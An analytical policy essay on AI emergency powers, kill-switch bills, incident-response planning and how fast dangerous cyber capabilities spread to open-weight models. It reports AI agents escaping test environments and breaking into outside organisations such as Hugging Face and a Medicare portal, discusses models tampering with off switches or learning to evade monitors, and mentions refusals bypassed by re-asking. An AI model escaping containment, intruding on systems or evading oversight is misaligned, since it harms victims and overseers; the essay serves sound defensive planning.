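The FRONTIER Act does better on reporting. It covers internal use, and it counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this includes any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems right, because the bill's exclusion for tests applies only to its clause on deception. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. However, neither bill's reporting clause requires a company to warn the organisation its model is attacking, even though in this case that organisation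 was the most able to limit the damage.

It is less clear whether the commerce secretary could have stopped the model. Nobody died, and the break-in didn't come near $1 billion in damage. But the thresholds apply to the risk rather than to the harm so far, and a secretary might argue that a thousand agents with stolen passwords and an unknown software flaw could do $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the break-in would not trigger anything under thresholds this high, though OpenAI's lawyers would have had a strong case against an order.

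Anthropic's draft has almost the same threshold but also requires convincing a judge. Cimino says the draft would let a court halt a model in internal use and would require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. So OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under that draft too, but a suspension would have been less likely than under the FRONTIER Act.

A lower threshold for smaller steps would fix much of this. Fifty deaths is a reasonable threshold for shutting down a product used by millions of people, but it is far too high for ordering a company to disconnect one internal test from the internet for a week, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

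An emergency order might have added little in July, because a company that finds its own agents attacking somebody already has strong reasons to stop them. Emergency powers are most useful when the company disagrees about the danger or about whether it has fixed the problem. They also help when the company would lose too much business by stopping alone.

### The case against these powers

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out the main objections, mostly by citing Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use the power in time to stop a cyberattack, and more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to build only what the government requires, which would give the public a "false baseline of safety". Because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, he fears the bill would hold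 back American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on.

Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". Its supporters dropped it partly because of fears that government control over the internet could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. Thierer sees the same dangers in giving officials a kill switch for any system that people use to communicate.

The worry about a single point of failure applies poorly to the Kill Switch Act, because Homeland Security would have no access to a developer's computers and the company would carry out each order itself. Thierer's comparison with commercial drones, which he says American rules have held back, is also loose, because drone makers needed years of approvals before they could operate, while the Act requires no approval to release a model. He is right that an order can't reach a Chinese laboratory, but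 the power could still be useful against an American company whose model is already causing harm.

Rep. Ted Lieu replies in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that advanced models are already hacking other companies without permission. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't address Thierer's concern about misuse of emergency powers. Events in June gave some evidence for that concern. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills, and the defence secretary, already in a public fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Officials may have had good technical reasons as well, but outsiders couldn't tell.

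The best reply to the fear that emergency powers will be misused is that, without a law, the government can still act through private letters. Mowshowitz, who wants strong emergency powers, and Rozenshtein, who called the June letter "standardless", both conclude that a formal process would be better. Anthropic also said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

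That reply only works if the new power replaces the improvised ones. The Kill Switch Act doesn't replace them, so a secretary who found its conditions inconvenient could still send an export letter. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration might get around that by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the model, which was one of the grounds in June.

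Anthropic's position on this point is less clear. According to CNA's report, Anthropic's draft bars every other department and official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. These statements could both be true if the ban applies only to suspensions on safety grounds, but then the draft has the same loophole as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer because it lost its best products for almost three weeks under export law, and legislators should insist on clear wording.

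Cato accepts that a real AI emergency might justify special powers but wants to limit them. It wants an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's internal warning or a rise in public anxiety would not be enough. It also wants legislatures to list which emergency tools apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

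Its argument for doing this early draws on the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, when people's views on the limits depended on what they thought of the governors. Nobody has yet used an emergency power designed for AI, so legislators can still debate the limits without defending or attacking a particular decision.

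### Building the switch before ordering anyone to use it

A legal order to restrict a model works as intended only if the company has the technical means to carry it out. In the June suspension, the government asked for a restriction on foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, so hundreds of millions of people lost access.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes the campaigner Brad Carson, who says that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". For a model that runs on its developer's computers, the basic switch is simple. The developer stops *inference*, the computing that produces each answer, and every user and agent relying on the model stops with it. Several things can still go wrong:

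- Copies may be running in places the company has lost track of, such as a research team's test or a partner's data centre.
- An agent may have left ordinary programs on other people's computers, and these keep running after the model stops.
- The model may be able to interfere with the switch, if the switch depends on software that the model can change.
- Engineers in a hurry may delete the records that investigators need.

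A company needs months to deal with these problems, so it has to start well before an order arrives. It needs a list of every running copy of the model, controls that work for one customer or one capability at a time, and an off switch that the model can't reach. It also needs to practice using the switch on a live system, because nobody knows whether it works until then.

The Kill Switch Act is strongest here. It would give Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring companies to maintain these abilities. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, and the department could inspect the company to check that the model had stopped. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no equivalent requirement. Congress could combine the Kill Switch Act's technical duties with the FRONTIER Act's time limits and hearings, since the bills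 conflict very little on these points.

When an agent runs outside its developer's control, officials need to know whose it is before they can order anyone to stop it. In September, House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill that would have NIST develop ways to find AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

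No shutdown switch works on weights that other people have downloaded, because they can run their copies without contacting the developer, and the developer has no list of them. The Kill Switch Act mainly covers systems that a company runs for others, so it may not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a student in another country who had simply downloaded the model's files. After the files are published, an order can still stop the developer from hosting the model or releasing a stronger version, but anyone with the necessary chips can keep running existing copies.

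## Writing and rehearsing response plans

An order to stop a model deals with only part of an emergency. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, somebody still has to tell the hospital, find out what the agent left behind, warn anyone else it may have reached, and decide when the developer can safely start again. A response plan assigns these jobs in advance. It mainly shortens the decision delay, because people don't have to spend the first day finding out whom to call and what they may order.

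*Loss of control* is the hardest case to plan for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Nothing catastrophic has happened yet, but two breaches in the summer of 2026 show how long the first steps of a response can take.

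### How long two real responses took

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published outside reports on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack ended.

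The second response was much slower. An OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, gives the delay between the breach and the notification as 84 days, which puts the breach on 18 June.

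The same piece gives two more delays. The last column of the table assumes that the affected organisation deletes its computer logs after 90 days, which the Mitiga executive calls typical.

| Incident | Delay | Time left to save the logs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9 days from the first attack until OpenAI identifies its agents | 81 days |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days until anyone detects it | 18 days |
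| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 84 days until OpenAI tells the government | 6 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About four months until Google confirms it | None |

Hugging Face could respond quickly because it noticed the intrusion itself, but other victims may not notice. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing until then, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

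Reporting deadlines would have removed only part of these delays, because the clock usually starts when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents in the Hugging Face attack, so a 72-hour deadline like New York's would not have sped up its disclosure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the breach and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline could have led OpenAI to tell the government one to five weeks sooner, but only closer monitoring of the agents could have led it to discover the breach earlier.

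If a breach like this were the first usable sign of a danger, an extra 84 days would cut the shelf version's chance of starting in time from 61% to 38% in the earlier worked example, where warnings average six months.

### What a plan has to settle

Each kind of crisis needs one body in charge of the response, even if several have a use for the information. After a break-in like July's, an American company could end up reporting to four bodies. Federal guidance published in October asks developers to meet any legal duty to report to law enforcement and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then to share details voluntarily with CAISSI and a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). A plan could put CISA in charge when AI agents are attacking computers, and a health agency in charge when a model has helped someone make a pathogen.

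The lead body also needs contacts who will answer at night. The Mitiga executive advises organisations to make themselves easy for AI companies to find, and to write notification duties into contracts with their agent suppliers. Such contracts wouldn't have helped most of the summer's victims, who weren't using the agents that attacked them. To cover such cases, a national cyber agency could keep an emergency contact for every essential service and pass on warnings.

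Severity levels tell people how far up to send a problem. The levels below are an invented example for incidents involving AI agents.

| Level | Example | Who leads | Who must hear, and when | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter blocks an agent from a forbidden website | The company's duty engineer | The agency, in a monthly list of near misses | Pause that agent |
| 2 | An agent reaches a computer outside its test | The company's head of security | The computer's owner and the cyber agency, the same day | Stop every agent in the test and cancel its passwords |
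| 3 | Agents break into several organisations or a public service | The national cyber agency | Other affected governments, within 24 hours | Stop internal use of the model |
| 4 | Agents threaten lives, or run where the developer can't stop them | A named minister | Operators of essential services, at once | Ask data centres to cut off named machines, and prepare an emergency order |

The Hugging Face attack would have reached level 3 because the agents also got into accounts at four other online services. Under this plan, OpenAI would have had to stop using the model internally without waiting for its executives to agree on how serious the attack was.

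Reporting deadlines can differ by level too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

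A legal deadline for reporting incidents can take years to come into force. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would generally give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still under review there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, the law does not require a power company to report an AI agent it finds in its network.

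Responders need to know in advance which steps they can take without asking permission. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidents from incidents in which responders face an adversary. An accident calls for a *circuit breaker*, a cut-off that responders can easily reset. An adversary calls for a planned series of escalating steps, each of which stays in force until responders are confident that they have contained the adversary. Escalation requires authority at the national-security level, and even preparing for it is politically difficult. Some steps could also disrupt shared infrastructure.

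In the first hour of an incident, nobody may know what kind it is, so it seems sensible to let a company's engineers use circuit breakers on their own authority while a minister decides whether to escalate. If the alarm turns out to be false, the engineers can reset the circuit breakers the same day.

The cut-off procedure has to work for AI agents. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many tools and online services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Responders also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, and they need good records of what it did. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its guidance on AI incidents that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

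### Deciding which incidents to escalate

A severity scale only helps if officials can tell where an incident belongs on it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country, then tried them on ten incidents. An assessor works through eight steps:

1. Check whether AI helped cause the incident.
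2. Check whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses.
3. Escalate at once if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody took its weights, or if the developer lost control of it. This applies even if nobody has suffered harm yet.
4. Look for recent incidents with the same root cause, and assess them together.
5. Judge what kind of harm has occurred and whether it is severe.
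6. Ask whether containing the incident needs several countries.
7. Ask whether permanent damage in one country will affect others.
8. For a near miss, ask whether it reveals a weakness that exists elsewhere.

The possible results are escalating the incident, alerting other countries or discarding the incident. Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The discarded incidents were a military use of AI, an alleged plot involving the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. A national agency would surely want to hear about the last two, so these criteria are better suited to deciding whether to call other governments than whether to open an investigation.

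The third step is the most useful for dangerous capabilities. A company may learn that somebody has stolen its weights but be unable to see what the thief does next. Under California's SB 53, though, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report smallpox from the first case. They would require a report before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects.

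The fourth step matters because an agency with all the reports may see a pattern that no single company can. According to SC Media, the AI evaluation firm Irregular later traced its customers' publicly disclosed incidents to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. No customer could have seen from its own incident alone that the incidents shared a cause. European banks already have to consider related computer incidents together when deciding whether to report.

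Numerical thresholds would make some of these judgements faster. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is clear but leaves out most incidents. The European financial rules use several much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration over 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. An AI agency could borrow that structure and adjust the figures after a year of reports.

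The test is fairly weak evidence because the researchers chose the incidents and judged the results of their own criteria. Another assessor might also have escalated one of the two alerts under the third step, since it came from the loss-of-control category. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified for escalation, but officials shouldn't have to debate what "losing control" means while agents are inside another company's servers. A plan could avoid that debate by listing a few past incidents that count as losing control.

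### The ten American practices

The US government's most direct response to the summer's breaches came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA brought out guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for all AI. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

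The agencies define an *SI control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may limit the task or keep humans in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review notes that the definition covers agents that move machinery or money without permission, as well as hacking.

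| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give an agent only the access its task needs |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Run drills, and assess the risks before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Place "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
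| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Save the weights, the logs and any actions the system blocked |
| Respond | 6. Limit or shut down the activity | Stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent used, not just its final target |
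| Report | 9. Notify the government | Report near-misses as well as incidents |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible |

The seventh practice is returning to normal operation. The company rebuilds its systems from verified copies, fixes the weaknesses that the agent used and tests the shutdown mechanism. It then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. This is difficult because training a model against whatever the monitors caught could make it better at avoiding them.

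Under the second practice, senior leaders must find the risk acceptable before a training run starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that outside auditors should assess the controls. The agencies also want companies to have both people and AI attack the controls, but to use AI only where an unintended action couldn't harm critical systems.

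The Mitiga executive's main objection is that the guidance does too little for victims. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, while he counts probably more than 80. By his account, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an agent, so the guidance was not mainly written for them. Under the sixth practice, a company should cancel the passwords it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel any others. He works for a firm that sells security services, but his point is fair. Under the eighth practice, companies should at least warn victims and share timelines and transcripts with them.

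He also dislikes the definition because an agent that follows a criminal's hidden instructions on a web page counts as instructed. That suits researchers who want to know how often agents go wrong by themselves, but it is a poor basis for an emergency response. Services Australia would need to block the agent whether or not someone had directed it, and investigators may take weeks to find out. Companies should therefore use the same first steps in both cases.

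These practices are voluntary, but The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark in contracts, insurance and lawsuits. It also advises companies to reconcile the evidence rules with their privacy duties before an incident, since both can apply to the same logs.

NIST plans to update its general advice on incident response, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders, which is another reason to prepare circuit breakers that can trigger without a meeting.

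### What exercises have shown

RAND ran 26 games about advanced AI between April 2025 and May 2026, using a method it calls "The Day After". Players face a plausible crisis and work out what it means and how to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. A game usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business leaders, AI policy experts and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

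In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could mean falling behind.

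RAND's recommendations include emergency spending powers that a legislature approves beforehand and that take effect when job losses reach a set level. RAND also wants governments to write playbooks in advance for dealing with dominant AI companies, from ordinary information-sharing to emergency intervention. The playbooks would also be useful if people lost control of an AI system, although neither scenario was about that.

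Repeating the game 26 times makes it less likely that one unusual group produced the results. But RAND designed all the games and wrote the crisis that every group started from. That scenario assumed severe disruption, so agreement among the players is not evidence that mass unemployment is coming. The games also can't prove that an emergency payment would work, since no real worker receives one. RAND's researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the result, so the findings also depend on how carefully they checked.

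A game is much better at showing that a plan will fail. The plan has a fault, however unrealistic the scenario, if three players each think another agency is in charge, or if nobody in the room can authorize spending or name the person to call at an AI company. Officials can fix problems like these the next morning at very little cost.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately rehearsing for scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, telecommunications, power or water supplies, according to an Axios report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* in October 2026. Many industry experts reportedly expected a major AI incident within six to twelve months. The rehearsals are evidence that company leaders take the danger seriously, but outsiders can't learn from them unless the companies share what went wrong. A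 rehearsal with only a developer's own staff also can't show whether a water company would understand the warning it received.

Government and industry have practised together at least once. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, in which participants looked for ways to share information and work together. The exercise was a useful start, but this kind of attack is a more familiar problem than an AI agent that attacks without being told to.

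A drill can test things that a discussion can't, such as response times. An agency could send a practice warning to every contact on its list on a Saturday evening and record how long each takes to reply. A developer could place a harmless test agent outside its permitted area and measure how long its monitors take to detect it. Either drill would give a figure in hours to compare with the 84 days in the Medicare case, and repeating it would show whether response times were improving.

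### National plans and the US-China channel

China has gone furthest in adding AI to an existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, more than a year before the American practices came out, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. The guide sets out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and the four phases that Chinese law uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

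Officials already know the system from floods and epidemics, which is an advantage. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped, because most existing rules concern content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each developer plan what it will do at each capability threshold. Voluntary promises have not been enough. In one survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

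Chinese regulators acted quickly in early 2026, when companies and local governments rushed to adopt an AI agent called OpenClaw. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and the national cyber response team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. This is weak evidence of how well China would handle a loss of control, because restricting a product in state-controlled offices is much easier than containing an agent that has already spread through private networks.

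Britain bases its emergency planning on a list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, whose two-year limit on emerging risks is poorly suited to AI. Officials could also assess what the government is able to do in many different crises, starting with the abilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated. For example, being able to cut off a data centre would be useful whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty AI agent caused the crisis.

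A national plan also has to cover incidents that begin abroad, as Australia's did. The United States and China took a step towards this after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. As of early October, the two governments had agreed to the channel and expected their next exchange by November.

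The channel could be most useful in the first days after an attack, when the victim doesn't know who is responsible. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government. In July, OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. With a similar delay, an American official who got a call from Beijing on the second day couldn't give a reliable answer, but could say that the government was checking with its AI companies and offer to share technical evidence. To do that, each government needs a duty officer who is allowed to speak before the facts are certain, and a list of contacts at every large AI developer in its country.

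## Acting before a capability spreads

Some safeguards have a deadline, which depends on how fast a dangerous capability spreads. If only one company has a model that can hack into power stations, the company can check the identity of every customer. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, those checks stop almost nobody, even if no attack has happened yet.

### How a capability spreads

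A dangerous capability usually appears first inside one company, and a rival may soon reach the same level independently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that made the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. Both appeared in April. Anthropic restricted its model to selected organisations, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 the same month. GPT-5.5 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, so Anthropic's restriction still delayed wider access to the stronger capability, although a company that holds back its own model can't control what its rivals sell.

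AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or ban users, who can also remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open models AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it if the thief shares the copy. A thief who keeps the copy secret may be harder to deal with because nobody else knows that the deadline for acting has passed. Leaks can happen quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

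A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by collecting the model's answers to many questions and training another model on them. This is called *distillation*. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that the Chinese company Z.ai had made its open-weight model GLM-5.2 this way, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Distillation requires heavy use of the original model, so a company that monitors its customers has some chance of noticing it.

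Even if nobody publishes, steals or copies anything, falling costs eventually put a capability within reach of more people. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Running a model gets cheaper too. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI.

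### Which safeguards survive the spread

The table sorts eight safeguards by how much protection they still give against a particular ability after it has spread.

| Safeguard | What it does at first | What happens after the ability spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Keeps criminals away from the only capable model | They use a different model | Loses nearly all its value |
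| Staged release | Lets defenders use the model first | Attackers have an equivalent | Loses nearly all its value |
| Usage monitoring | Lets the company notice an attacker and cut off access | The attacker runs a private copy | Loses nearly all its value |
| Weight security | Stops a thief from copying the model | The thief can download one just as good | Loses nearly all its value |
| Chip export controls | Limit who can train such a model | Training needs fewer chips each year | Decays |
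| Oversight of large computing clusters | Shows a government who could be training one | Smaller clusters become sufficient | Decays |
| Repaired software | Removes a flaw | An attack on that flaw still fails | Lasts |
| Stronger public defences, such as disease monitoring | Detect an outbreak early | They work whichever model the attacker used | Lasts |

The sorting is approximate. Screening may still deter a lazy criminal, because using a company's website is easier than running a large model at home. Fixing one flaw doesn't protect against the next, and a stronger model may find flaws that today's models miss.

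Chip controls lose effectiveness over time because they work by making the ability expensive. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whichever models are currently the most advanced, while a *fixed-capability target* is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Export controls can't stop someone from keeping eight chips in a basement, but they have a better chance of limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand, roughly the number needed to train the most advanced models.

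Safeguards that lose nearly all their value when one capability spreads regain it with the next. Suppose anyone can download a model that finds flaws in hospital software, but only one company has a model that can carry out a whole attack without help. Screening customers is then pointless for the first ability but as useful as ever for the second. A company that dismantled its screening team when the first ability spread would have to rebuild it, probably in a hurry. Each new level of ability brings a new deadline, but the company can reuse the same staff and locks, which makes them a better investment than the table alone suggests.

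### How long the lag lasts

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

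This test favors open models. An open model counts as having caught up if it outscores the closed one in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the benchmark scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate would lengthen the average lag to six months. Epoch AI adds that its method may understate the gap, since the index leaves out models that companies never release and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because developers tune them to the public ones.

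A general index is a poor measure of a particular danger, so AISI measured cyber ability directly. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested the models on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview completed three times in ten, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

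AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Its testers also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so both figures may be slightly too long. When AISI wrote in July, open models had only caught up with closed models from before the jumps in April. AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

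Later results suggest that the lag didn't shrink much further during 2026. In August, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a new record for open models in a joint British and American test but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so these figures can't show that the lag has grown since July. A planner might reasonably assume a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities and prepare for the shorter end.

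That assumption doesn't transfer to biology. AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others.

Defenders also get different amounts of time to prepare, depending on when they learn of the capability. The lag between closed and open models starts when a company releases the closed model, though its own staff may have used the model for months by then. A defender with early access can use most of the lag, but a hospital that first hears of the capability when an open model appears gets none of it.

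### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this lag an *adaptation buffer*, the time available to build defences between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees about the danger and is open to all three measures, but she objects to relying on them indefinitely.

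She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, rules against the spread of a given AI capability would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

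Toner would instead use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. For cyberattacks, her examples include teaching power and water system operators what is coming, building the newest AI into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

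A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide availability, so that the buffer ends later, and by forecasting the capability clearly, so that defenders can start before the model exists. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

Her argument has limits, most of which she states herself. A buffer could be too short for people to finish preparing, or several dangers could arrive at once. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't expect the strategy to work against AI that escapes human control, since people have much less experience adapting to that.

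Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case in 2024, with a more systematic way of choosing defences. They describe a chain of five stages: the development of an AI system, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm, and the wider effects of that harm. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. *Adaptation* takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the last three.

Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can hide staff contact details to make the emails harder to send (*avoidance*), train staff and limit who can open the files to make the emails less likely to work (*defence*), and keep some false documents on its servers to reduce the damage from a successful theft (*remedy*). A planner who finds no good defence can use the framework to look for avoidance or remedy measures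 instead.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They don't estimate how long one cycle would take, but they draw a comparison with smoking, where it took decades to introduce measures after people widely understood the harm. A buffer of four to seven months leaves time only for responses already chosen.

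### What starting two months late costs

An invented example shows how quickly delay uses up the buffer. A new model finds a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and a repair is available at once. Every three months, half of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install it. The share repaired after *t* months is

1 − 2^(−*t*/3)

| An open model can exploit the flaw after | Hospitals repaired if work starts at once | Hospitals repaired if work starts two months late | Extra hospitals still vulnerable |
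|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 603 (60%) | 370 (37%) | 233 |
| 7 months | 802 (80%) | 685 (69%) | 117 |

Starting late leaves about 59% more hospitals exposed in both cases, but the delay exposes twice as many additional hospitals when the buffer is short, because fewer have finished after four months. A two-month delay is realistic, since the White House allowed about that long in June for designing its testing framework.

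Doubling the speed of repair gets the fix to as many hospitals as doubling the buffer. If half of the remaining hospitals installed the fix every six weeks instead of every three months, 84% would have it after four months. At the slower rate, reaching 84% would take eight months. Governments can pay for extra technicians without persuading any foreign company to delay a release.

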